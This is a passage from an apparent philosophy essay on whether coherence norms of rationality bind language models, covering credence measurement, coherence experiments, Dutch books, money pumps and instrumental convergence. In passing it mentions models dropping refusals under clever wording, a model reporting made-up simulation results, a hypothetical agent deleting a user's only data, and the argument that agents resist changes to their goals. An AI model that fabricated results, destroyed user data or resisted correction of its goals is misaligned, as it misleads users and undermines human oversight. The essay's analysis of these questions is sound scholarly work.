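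Sarma also points to models' failures, such as agreeing with users' false statements, inventing legal citations, and dropping their refusals when someone words a request cleverly. These failures show that trained restraints can fail, but people's restraints fail too. Sarma counts a person's lapse as a violation of a norm, not as evidence that no norm applied, because the person could have stopped. Whether a trained network ever has that ability depends on the network and can't be determined from its training objective.

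In any case, Sarma's conditions require too much of coherence. Most people who think there is a reason to be coherent accept that other reasons can outweigh it. An agent that gave up coherence by accepting a contradiction to prevent a war could still be subject to the norm.

### Keeping score

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models cannot be bound by norms, and his argument does not depend on how they work. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. If you assert that the last train has left, you commit yourself to what follows from it, and other people keep track of that commitment. They may ask how you know, hold you to it later, or stop trusting you. Fenoglio argues that people treat a model's sentences as moves in this game, but only the people keep track of commitments. If a model's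 output is wrong, the model has broken no commitment of its own, and whoever relied on the output is responsible for it.

He holds that being a player is a position in a social practice, not an ability, so better reasoning or more accurate reports about its own states couldn't show that a model had become a player. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) similarly argues that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

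This fits how people now treat most AI systems, but it makes too much depend on that treatment. Courts that refused to hear enslaved people's testimony denied them a position in the courts' practice, but those people could still have coherent or incoherent beliefs. Fenoglio could reply that enslaved people kept score with one another. But AI agents that work in teams can also challenge each other's claims, and he discounts the conventions that arise among interacting models because he thinks their standing as norms still depends on people. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position of their own.

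Responsibility is also a poor guide to whether coherence norms apply. A four-year-old who believes both that her teacher will be nice tomorrow and that her teacher won't be nice tomorrow is irrational, although nobody would hold her responsible for damage she did as a result. So one can agree that people must answer for what AI systems do without agreeing that the systems are arational.

Another social account treats people and language models as more alike. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model people as completing patterns much as language models do, by asking in effect what someone like them does in a situation like this. They treat rationality as meeting the standards of justification that a particular community enforces. This explains why a physicist and a literary critic expect different kinds of argument,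 but it explains less well why Ravi's contradictory views about taxes look senseless to people across the political spectrum. And if the norms of rationality are social norms, they may give people no more reason to comply than the rules of fashion do.

### Responding to someone's reasons

Sekatskaya gives the most favourable verdict on current systems. She uses a test from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this test, an agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one other possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. The agent need not get things right in the actual case.

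Sekatskaya argues that language models may pass. Their developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these demands often conflict. If a friend asks what you think of his mediocre novel, no fixed rule determines how frank you should be, so you have to weigh what he wants against what is true. Models handle requests like this all the time. She asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its own.

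The disk-space agent in version B might also pass. It overlooked the log, but suppose it would have left the folder alone if the user had mentioned the log in her request. Its failure would then resemble that of a person who misses something in front of her, and we would more naturally call the agent irrational than arational.

But the test requires success in only one other situation, and it doesn't settle whose reasons the system responds to. A navigation system changes its route to avoid a traffic jam. The jam is a reason for the driver to go another way, and the device responds to it reliably without having its own reason to avoid traffic. The loss of the research data is a reason for the user to want the folder left alone. An agent that stopped because of the log would be responding to her reason, and we would need a further argument to show that the agent had one too.

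## Which part of a trained system holds beliefs, and how coherent they are

Coherence is a relation among the attitudes of one agent. If you believe that the last train has left and your sister believes that it hasn't, one of you is wrong, but neither is incoherent. The simpler file-clearing system had a credence of 0.97 that the folder holds only temporary files and 0.10 that it doesn't. If it gave one figure in a conversation on Monday and the other in a separate conversation on Tuesday, the two credences are incoherent only if the same agent took part in both conversations.

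### Weights, conversations and personas

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "virtual entities" bound to particular conversations. He rejects the model's weights as the agent, though they may seem the obvious candidate because every conversation with the model uses the same ones. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasons. The weights define an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and a model behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs describes it. The hardware is no better a candidate, since one server may handle your first message and another your second, while each handles many other people's conversations at the same time.

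The remaining candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. Chalmers adds that the agent can survive a change of model halfway through, provided the new model continues the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin disagree. While a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. When researchers had Claude write a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the words towards that ending. A replacement model would have only the transcript and might plan a different rhyme, so Beckmann and Butlin think such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other.

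They also take seriously the idea that the agent is a persona, a stable character with its own values and apparent beliefs, such as the helpful assistant that most chatbots present. Fine-tuning a model on something as narrow as insecure code can bring out a broadly malicious persona. Some evidence suggests that whether a model internally represents a claim as true or false depends on which persona is active. If so, when a user tricks the assistant into playing a villain, the villain's answers may contradict the assistant's earlier ones without either being incoherent, because they are different agents.

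Smolin and Wilder measured how much conversations with the same model differ. They had two models reason about a case several times from scratch, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each passage of reasoning. About half of the variation in answers on a given case came from differences between the passages, but answers after one passage still helped predict answers after another. This suggests that some beliefs belong to the model and others form within a conversation, so it may be a mistake to look for a single bearer of them all.

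### What each candidate can revise

The candidates differ in whether they can change their minds while people are using the system.

| Candidate | What can change in use |
|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing, unless developers retrain or edit them |
| One conversation | Its views, as new text arrives |
| A persona within one conversation | Its views, though a large enough change may replace it with another persona |
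| A persona across all of a model's conversations | Nothing that a single conversation could teach it |

Hofweber and colleagues point out that when engineers edit a model's beliefs, the change comes from outside and isn't the model's own response to reasons, much as a belief a surgeon implanted in you wouldn't be yours. So developers being able to retrain a model doesn't mean that the model can change its mind.

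Setiya argues that an agent who ought to be coherent, but can't give up a belief, ought to intend whatever that belief calls for. This applies only to an agent that can still form the intention, like the ruler who could still decide to kill his rival. Fixed weights can't drop an old belief, but they can't form a new intention either, so the argument doesn't apply if the weights are the agent.

A conversation can usually both form an intention and drop the view that calls for it. Once the disk-space agent reads the log, it can give up its view that it ought to delete the folder. But training can also give a conversation a view that no text will change. Suppose training has made a model so sure that folders named "temp" are disposable that, even after reading the log, the agent still represents deletion as what it ought to do. It can form the intention to delete the folder but can't drop the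 view that it ought to. If it ought to be coherent, and Setiya's principle about means is correct, it ought to intend to delete the user's only copy of her data.

### Credences from token probabilities

To find out whether a model's credences are coherent, one first has to say what they are. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to propositions. Hofweber and colleagues bridge the gap with the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and the probabilities the model gives to possible replies:

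cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Here as(*p*) is the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", and ds(*p*) is the total probability of replies that dissent. Dividing by their sum leaves out replies that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the subject. Counting only "yes" would make the model look less confident than it is. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

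| Question | Assent | Dissent | Other replies | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the case that *p*? | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9 |
| Is it the case that not-*p*? | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.3 |

The credences in *p* and not-*p* add up to 1.2, and the formula allows this. Hofweber and colleagues want such a mismatch to count against a model's rationality, so they don't rule it out by definition.

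Suppose the system will buy a bet at any price up to its credence. It pays 0.90 for a ticket that returns 1 if *p* is true, and 0.30 for a ticket that returns 1 if *p* is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so the system pays 1.20, gets back 1, and loses 0.20 whether or not *p* is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Whether the sure loss gives the system a reason to be coherent is a separate question.

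The formula has some problems as an account of belief. A person who is 90% sure of rain doesn't answer "no" one time in ten when asked whether it will rain, but a model may do that if software samples its replies at random. The probability of "yes" may also be high because training rewarded agreeable answers. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their method fails for models that can lie. The result also depends on what comes before the question. The formula describes how a fresh conversation would begin if nothing comes before the question, and it may give a very different number after an hour of discussion.

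### Why next-word prediction might guarantee incoherence

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, which has circulated as a manuscript since 2024, argues that a next-word predictor will give incoherent answers even when its token probabilities fit together perfectly. Let A and B be claims that can't both be true, and suppose that a model gives these probabilities:

| Question | Yes | No |
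|---|---|---|
| Is A true? | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Is B true? | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Is A or B true? | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The model's credences of 0.4 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.8 in "A or B" are coherent by Hofweber and colleagues' formula, because 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. But if software always picks the most probable reply, the model denies A, denies B and affirms that one of them is true. If software draws replies at random instead, the model may give contradictory answers to the same question.

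People do much the same when they guess. Someone at a three-horse race might say that the favourite won't win, that the second favourite won't win, and that one of the two will. Some philosophers think such guesses are perfectly rational, so Goldstein turns to cases that he considers harder to excuse. Suppose the model is undecided between three views about how likely A and B are:

| Probability the model gives to the view | A | B | A or B |
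|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If you ask how likely A is, the most probable reply is 30%. For B it is 40%. But two of the views agree that A or B is 30% likely, so that reply has a probability of 0.6 and beats 70%. The model therefore says 30%, 40% and 30%, when the last figure should be the sum of the other two. A person with the same doubts would average the three views. For A, that gives

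0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%.

The averages for B and for A or B are 25% and 46%, so this person's answers are coherent.

Suppose the model also bets at the prices it states, on tickets that pay $100. It buys a ticket on A for $30 and a ticket on B for $40, and sells a ticket on A or B for $30. It owes on the ticket it sold whatever it wins on the two it bought, so it always loses $40.

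Choices raise the same problem. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. Then it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. If it will pay a little for each swap, someone can keep offering it swaps around this cycle until its money runs out.

The argument assumes that token probabilities fit the meaning of the questions, so that the figure for "A or B" follows from the figures for A and for B. It would not apply to a model that broke this rule, for instance by giving "no" a probability of 1 for "A or B" after rejecting each claim separately. Goldstein replies that such a model would predict text badly, since people who accept A usually accept "A or B" too. He also assumes that the model remains uncertain about how to answer questions about likelihoods and preferences, which he thinks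 training encourages by penalising extreme predictions.

Goldstein accepts that neither assumption prevents coherence within a single conversation. If the model has already said that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, only one answer about the probability of A or B fits the text, and a good predictor can be almost certain of it. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which his argument challenges, from the agent of a context, which could be coherent until the conversation ends.

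This concession may apply more widely than he allows. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning is part of the conversation. A model that has just worked out an average of 21% can give that answer with near certainty, for the same reason that it can say 70% in Goldstein's example. If the model does the sum correctly in separate conversations, its answers will cohere, even though it can't access one conversation from another. Incoherence is then guaranteed only where the model reaches different numbers in different conversations, and experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

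### Separate conversations and shared ones

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) directly tested the difference between separate and shared conversations. They built 30 scenarios from forecasting questions. Some paired an event with its negation, some described the same event in different words, and some used a series of events, each including the one before, so the probabilities should never fall. They put the questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

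When each question had its own conversation, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. It gave Russia a 60% chance of holding at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of holding at least 75%. When all the questions in a scenario were in one conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma.

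In calculating these rates, Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation, so a mismatch of one percentage point counts as much as Gemini's 23-point mismatch over Taiwan. At least one pair that they treat as equivalent isn't quite equivalent, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But the Taiwan and Donbas answers are incoherent by any standard, if a single agent gave them.

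Coherence is also easier in a shared conversation. A model that can see it has said 35% only has to subtract from 100, so its answer may reflect arithmetic on the transcript rather than a settled view about Taiwan. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a related failure in a game of Twenty Questions, where the model secretly chooses a target and answers yes or no. Its internal target can drift while its answers remain consistent with each other, so someone who read only the answers would not notice the change.

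Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, also asked every question in a separate conversation, but found much smaller mismatches. He tested the law of total probability, which connects the probability of an event to its probability under each of several possibilities. In one item, a model has to judge from a set of reports whether a textile plant will close. A newspaper called the Gazette may be careful or careless, and the correct figures are these:

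| Gazette | Probability | Chance of closure if so |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.258 | 0.114 |
| Careless | 0.742 | 0.374 |

The overall chance of closure must then be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked seven models for each of these five numbers separately and compared the direct answer about closure with the answer that the other four implied. Each model received the same 1,590 prompts. He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event will happen to the probability that it won't. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The average gap was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol (0.08) and Claude Opus 5.5 (0.12), and largest for Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.37), a smaller and faster model. For the two most coherent models, the direct and implied answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average.

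A gap might only mean that a model's answers shift with the wording, so Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted across them. For GLM 5.3, most of the gap was noise from the wording, which averaging over several answers would reduce. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but much more of it persisted. Claude Opus 5.5 showed no detectable persistent gap. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 83 comparisons per model.

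The type of question seems to explain much of the difference between the two studies. Potash put the relevant evidence in every prompt. When that evidence included all the numbers and a simple calculation was enough, every model averaged a gap of 0.055 or less. The gaps grew when the prompts used words such as "usually" and the event depended on several linked claims, reaching 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku. Questions about Taiwan or the next American president give models even less to calculate from. Potash also tested newer models and averaged the size of the gaps, whereas Filbry and colleagues counted violations. Both results count against a simple version of Goldstein's conclusion. Separate conversations are often badly incoherent, but they can agree almost exactly when the evidence settles the answer and the model can work it out.

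### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder looked for coherence between models' statements and their decisions. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the culprit in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked the model how likely something was in three prompts and asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, in 13 others. They then fitted one degree of belief to each case and used it to predict answers they had held back.

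For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, which also tended to demand a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. This effect largely disappeared in the most capable models. When those models were asked for a probability, their answer had over 90% of the predictive power of the fitted number.

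A model can be predictable in this way and still break the probability axioms. Suppose it overstates every probability by 10 percentage points. It gives 70% to an event it treats as 60% likely and 50% to the event's negation. A single number predicts both answers, but they add up to 120%. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, make a similar distinction, since an agent may sincerely hold beliefs and act on them even if those beliefs aren't fully consistent as probabilities. A model might also report probabilities that add up correctly but ignore them when it decides. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, a study of medical diagnosis, sets out conditions under which a model's decisions show that the probabilities it reports can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent.

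### Changing beliefs in response to evidence

The requirements so far concern attitudes held at one time. Bayes' theorem gives a standard for changing credences as evidence comes in. The new odds between two hypotheses equal the old odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis as under the second.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to models that had only learned to predict text. In one example, a speaker says that he prefers reading social observers, and the model must judge whether his favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers compared how much the model's odds changed after the remark with the change implied by the model's own probabilities. The correlation between the two rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2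 to 0.74 for a model with about 15 billion weights.

But every model updated too little on the evidence. Imran and colleagues list slopes between about 0.3 and 0.5. With a slope of 0.5, evidence that should multiply the odds by 100 multiplies them by only 10. Correlation does not measure this problem, because updates that are all half the proper size on a logarithmic scale still correlate perfectly with the right ones. Imran and colleagues suspect that this explains why an earlier study, which measured errors instead, found that GPT-4 was no more Bayesian than its predecessor.

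Filbry and colleagues found that written reasoning makes a large difference to the accuracy of models' probabilities. They invented families of proteins with made-up names, told models how likely each experimental result was for each family, and asked for new probabilities after each experiment. In one case, a Gemma 4 model gave a hypothesis 64.3% when it answered immediately and 96.7%, the correct probability, when it reasoned first. Harder problems could not be solved exactly on paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that one of them called for a simulation, but it had no way to run one. It reported made-up results instead and gave about 85% to a hypothesis whose correct probability was 26%. With a tool for running code, it gave 27%.

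Another test doesn't require knowing the right answer. If you update coherently, the credence you expect to have after the next piece of evidence must equal your credence now. Someone who is 60% sure of rain and expects the forecast to make her surer should be surer already. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts earlier experiments with simple random data in which language models violated this condition.

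*AGM-Bench* tests full beliefs instead of credences, using standards from the AGM theory of belief revision. Across 2,400 scenarios, seven models nearly always accepted new information and ended up with consistent beliefs. But they often changed more than they needed to and dropped beliefs that the new information didn't affect. After several successive revisions, they also kept claims they should have withdrawn. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions but got worse faster over a series. Those models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better.

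This failure is easy to miss if one checks only whether the agent's states are coherent at a single moment. Suppose the disk-space agent reads the log, gives up its belief about the folder, and also forgets that the user asked for 50 gigabytes. Its remaining states would be consistent, but the log gave it no reason to drop the request.

### Coherent behaviour and being bound by a norm

A spreadsheet can rescale a list of numbers so that they always add up to 1, as probabilities must, yet a spreadsheet is neither rational nor irrational. So how often a system satisfies a coherence requirement doesn't show whether the requirement binds it.

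The models that Imran and colleagues tested had only learned to predict text, so coherence norms don't apply to them on Hofweber and colleagues' account. Even so, the larger models were more Bayesian than the smaller ones. If the account is correct, this trend is a regularity in how the models predict text rather than progress towards meeting a requirement.

Training data can also produce regularities. Hofweber and colleagues mention experiments in which they trained a model from scratch on text whose consistency they controlled. The model's probabilities tracked how inconsistent the text was, which they take as a sign that rational norms have some effect. But a model that simply copied its data would also become more coherent as the data did. A model that was more coherent than its training text would be better evidence of such an effect.

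Measurements of coherence matter more directly to whether a system has beliefs at all. On many theories of mind, a system has beliefs only if attributing fairly coherent beliefs and desires to it explains what it does. People aren't perfectly coherent, but Goldstein thinks we can explain their lapses as departures from a general tendency to act sensibly, caused by noise or particular biases. He argues that a language model's lapses are different because its token probabilities already explain everything it outputs. That doesn't seem to follow, since a complete account of someone's neurons would also explain everything she says, and it would still be useful to know what she believes.

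The same goes for capable models. The predictions Smolin and Wilder fitted in two domains remained accurate in a third, and also when they described the stakes in a new way. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. But the sceptic would have little basis for that denial on accounts that make belief a matter of successful prediction.

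We may learn more from Fleig-Goldstein's test of commitment, which is based on how a system responds to its own contradictions. A model that had given 35% and 88% in separate conversations would do well on it by going back to the evidence about Taiwan and revising whichever figure the evidence didn't support. Filbry and colleagues' shared conversations don't test this, because a model that can see its earlier answer can avoid the contradiction by subtraction, even if the evidence didn't support that answer.

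## Whether exploitability or training gives an agent a reason to be coherent

In separate conversations about Taiwan, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave probabilities of 35% and 88% for opposite outcomes. If it paid 35 cents and 88 cents for $1 tickets on those outcomes, it would lose 23 cents on every pair, whatever China did. Many writers on AI safety expect advanced AI systems to be coherent because a capable system wouldn't keep making trades that are sure to lose.

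### From sure losses to expected utility

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Its conclusion is that advanced systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility. To work out the expected value of a bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails, you weight each result by its probability:

0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4 = £3.

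Expected utility works the same way, except that a number for how desirable the agent finds each outcome replaces the money. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. If an agent's preferences break any of four axioms, someone can lead it through a series of trades to a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. So their preferences will satisfy the axioms.
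4. Any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility.
5. So advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

The axioms are:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same.
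- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a version of line 4 in the 1940s. The case for line 2 is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and a system that gives money away for nothing isn't competent.

Transitivity is the easiest axiom to connect with losses. Suppose an agent that buys online storage prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. It starts with plan C.

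| Offer | Plan after the swap | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Swap C for B | B | $1 |
| Swap B for A | A | $2 |
| Swap A for C | C | $3 |

The agent is back where it started and has lost $3. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

An agent that knew all three offers in advance could escape this pump. It would foresee that if it traded for plan A, it would then pay to return to C, so it would stop at B, having paid $1 for a plan it prefers to C. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has therefore designed more elaborate pumps that work even on agents that know the offers in advance.

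### Avoiding the loss without complete preferences

Elliott Thornley objects that line 1 isn't a theorem, though writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to support it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences fit expected utility and has nothing to do with losses. The Dutch book theorem is about losses, but it constrains only credences, and an agent with coherent credences can have any preferences. The complete class theorem, also often cited, is about policies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

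That leaves the money-pump arguments, which need assumptions about how an agent will choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that Gustafsson, who gives the most extensive set, argues for completeness first and then relies on it in his arguments for the other axioms. So if the argument for completeness fails, that weakens the others too.

Thornley gives the example of a woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album who prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, as most people are between two $10 notes, she would prefer whichever option had a dollar added to it. But here an extra dollar might not give her a preference. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

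Now suppose she has the egg and a dollar. Someone offers her the album for both, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer what she has. He then offers her only the egg back for the album. She may accept that too, and if she does, she will have lost a dollar without ever acting against a preference.

But she doesn't have to accept both offers. She could follow the rule of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up the egg with the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. She loses nothing by refusing, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

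The rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can predict her own choices. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If both were worse than X, she would have foreseen this and kept X. If only Y is worse than X, the rule tells her to take Z. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But since she prefers X to Y, transitivity would then mean that she also preferred X to Z, and Z would be worse than X too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* credits Petersen with a formal rule of this kind that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

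One reply is that following the rule is irrational. Gustafsson defends decision-tree separability, which is roughly the principle that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still ahead of you. The woman breaks this principle by keeping the album because of an egg and a dollar she can no longer have. But Gustafsson wants to show that the axioms are requirements of rationality, whereas Thornley asks only whether advanced AI systems will satisfy them. A system could follow the rule and keep its money even if following the rule is irrational.

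Bales replies differently, suspecting that the argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how systems behave. One could develop this by noting that the woman, after giving up the egg and the dollar, acts just like someone who prefers the album to the egg alone. But if she had started with the album, she might have swapped it for the egg. To fit both patterns, an observer has to let the value she puts on the egg depend on what she has already turned down. Utilities that can depend on an agent's whole history will fit almost any behaviour, so they allow hardly any predictions.

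### Paying for a tiny bit of safety

Bales thinks the argument fails anyway, because nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate continuity. Suppose the disk-space agent most prefers to clear the disk and keep the user's data safe, then to leave the disk full with the data safe, and least prefers to lose the data. If it would rather leave the disk full than accept any risk to the data, however small, it violates continuity.

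Such an agent might pay a cent for a backup that removes a one-in-ten risk to the data, and would pay the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The second payment may be wasteful, but it still buys a little safety, so it isn't a sure loss. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, and he doubts that advanced systems will necessarily avoid it. Some users might even want an agent that never takes risks with their files.

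Avoiding every sure loss could also take too much computation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still mentions coherence theorems as one reason to expect AI agents to maximise expected utility, but says a serious drawback of this picture is that it assumes unlimited computing power. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that maximising expected utility isn't always a rational use of limited resources. A capable system might accept an occasional bad trade because checking every trade would use more resources than it saved.

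We would learn little from even a sound version of the argument without some idea of what a system wants. An agent that maximises expected utility could aim to serve its user's interests or to fill the disk with copies of one photograph. Bales concludes that finding out which goals a system is likely to develop sometimes matters more than having a formal model of its decisions.

### A prediction, a developer's reason and an agent's reason

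A farmer who breeds chickens for meat can predict that the next generation will be heavy, and he has a reason to want heavy birds. It doesn't follow that a chicken has a reason to be heavy, and the weight may cripple it. The same three claims come apart for AI systems:

- Training will make the systems coherent.
- Developers have reasons to make them coherent.
- The systems themselves have a reason to be coherent.

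Omohundro and Yudkowsky's argument is meant to support the prediction, but whether the prediction is true depends partly on what training rewards. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) proves that training to predict text can reward incoherence. Suppose half the writers in a collection of text assert a claim and half deny it, and that 70% of those who assert it write formally while 70% of those who deny it write informally. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. Someone could sell it a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents in formal English, buy the ticket back for 30 cents in informal English, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim was true.

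More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because in the training text an author's style is evidence of what she will say. But when a user asks a question, the user's style is not evidence about the answer. Developers who want an assistant rather than a mimic therefore have a reason to add something to the training objective. Dragonevskiy describes the problem as a mismatch between what the objective rewards and what users need, not as a mistake in the predictor's reasoning.

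If the system itself has goals that require money, a Dutch book would set it back, so it would have a reason to avoid one. People have the same reason, but it depends on circumstances. The woman with credences of 0.6 in *p* and 0.41 in not-*p* can't lose anything on a desert island, where there is nobody to bet against. Elsewhere she could refuse to bet, or an eccentric might pay her to stay incoherent. She would be equally incoherent in all these cases, so the danger of losing money can't be what makes her incoherent.

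A Dutch book can still reveal that an agent's credences are incoherent, even though it doesn't make them so. If she would pay a total of $1.01 for a ticket on *p* and a ticket on not-*p*, which she could work out are together worth exactly $1, her valuations clash before anyone offers her a bet. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of credences is open to a Dutch book if and only if it breaks the probability axioms, so the test is exact. But an exact test for incoherence needn't explain what is wrong with being incoherent, and anyone who wants that explanation has to go back to the other proposals, such as Korsgaard's appeal to agency.

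An AI agent that trades online will meet far more people looking for such openings than the islander does, so it may have a strong practical reason not to leave any. But the money it loses will often be its user's. In that case the user has the reason, and the agent has one only if it has its own stake in the user's interests.

### Training against incoherence

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes that developers measure incoherence and penalise it in training. His measures need no information about the world, only the model's own answers to invented problems. For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked. Against the simpler file-clearing system, with its credences of 0.97 and 0.10, the best a bettor can do with a total stake of a dollar is to sell it two tickets that each return 50 cents if they win:

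- The system pays 0.97 × $0.50 + 0.10 × $0.50 = $0.535.
- Exactly one ticket wins, so it gets back $0.50.
- The penalty is 0.035.

This is also the amount by which the system would have to lower each credence to make them add up to 1.

Andrews uses choices between baskets of goods to test preferences. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on each of two days. On Monday, apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and it buys two apples and four pears. On Tuesday, apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and it buys four apples and two pears. Each day it spent $10 when the other day's basket would have cost only $8. It therefore seems to prefer the basket with more pears on Monday and the one with more apples on Tuesday. If more fruit is always better, no fixed utility function fits both choices. The standard index of efficiency is 0.8 here, so the penalty is 0.2. Another of Andrews's tests checks whether a model's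 investments fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function.

Andrews recommends fixing a role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions so that the answers belong to one agent, because it isn't clear that probabilities given in different roles should agree.

Andrews reports no training experiments of his own, but Dragonevskiy trained small models against a bettor that looked for Dutch books. The guaranteed profit from bets on a claim and its negation fell about a hundredfold, and the models also became more coherent on a type of question that the training hadn't covered. But half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. This could happen because a model that gives 50% to every claim and to its negation can never lose on such a pair. Adding a reward for calibration, meaning probabilities that match how often things are true, to the training objective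 solved this without making the models less accurate. In a larger model, incoherence fell almost to zero while confidence rose almost to the maximum on most questions, so some of its apparent coherence was overconfidence.

Developers may have reasons to use these penalties, such as sparing users contradictory advice or stopping strangers from draining their accounts, but the penalties don't give the trained system a reason to be coherent. Like a reward, a penalty acts on the system from outside, and the learned policy need not represent it. A developer could use penalties to produce a perfectly coherent system even if Kolodny is right that coherence gives no one a reason.

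Developers also have no reason to put coherence above everything else. Andrews stresses that a model could pass every test of coherence even if its probabilities and goals were terrible. The disk-space agent's credences would incur no penalty, even though its view of the folder is false.

### Changing one's goals

Money pumps also work on agents who are coherent at every moment but keep changing their minds. Suppose a man prefers coffee to tea on Monday and pays $1 to swap his tea for coffee. On Tuesday he prefers tea and pays $1 to swap back. He now has his original tea and $2 less. It seems more natural to say that he changed his mind and lost money as a result than that he was irrational, which suggests that liability to loss isn't always a sign of irrationality. Still, if he cares about money and can foresee the loss, he has a reason to make his tastes more stable.

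Many writers on AI think that advanced systems will have a much more general reason to keep their goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains instrumental convergence as the idea that certain goals are useful for achieving almost any other goal, so we can expect agents to pursue them even if we know nothing about what they ultimately want. Keeping one's final goals is often proposed as one of these useful goals. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the standard argument. If an agent cares only about maximising a utility function and foresees that an act would change that function, it will never choose that act, because afterwards it would no longer maximise the original function.

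In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires agents to keep their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. We can use only means-rationality to predict what agents with unknown goals will do. But they argue that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has.

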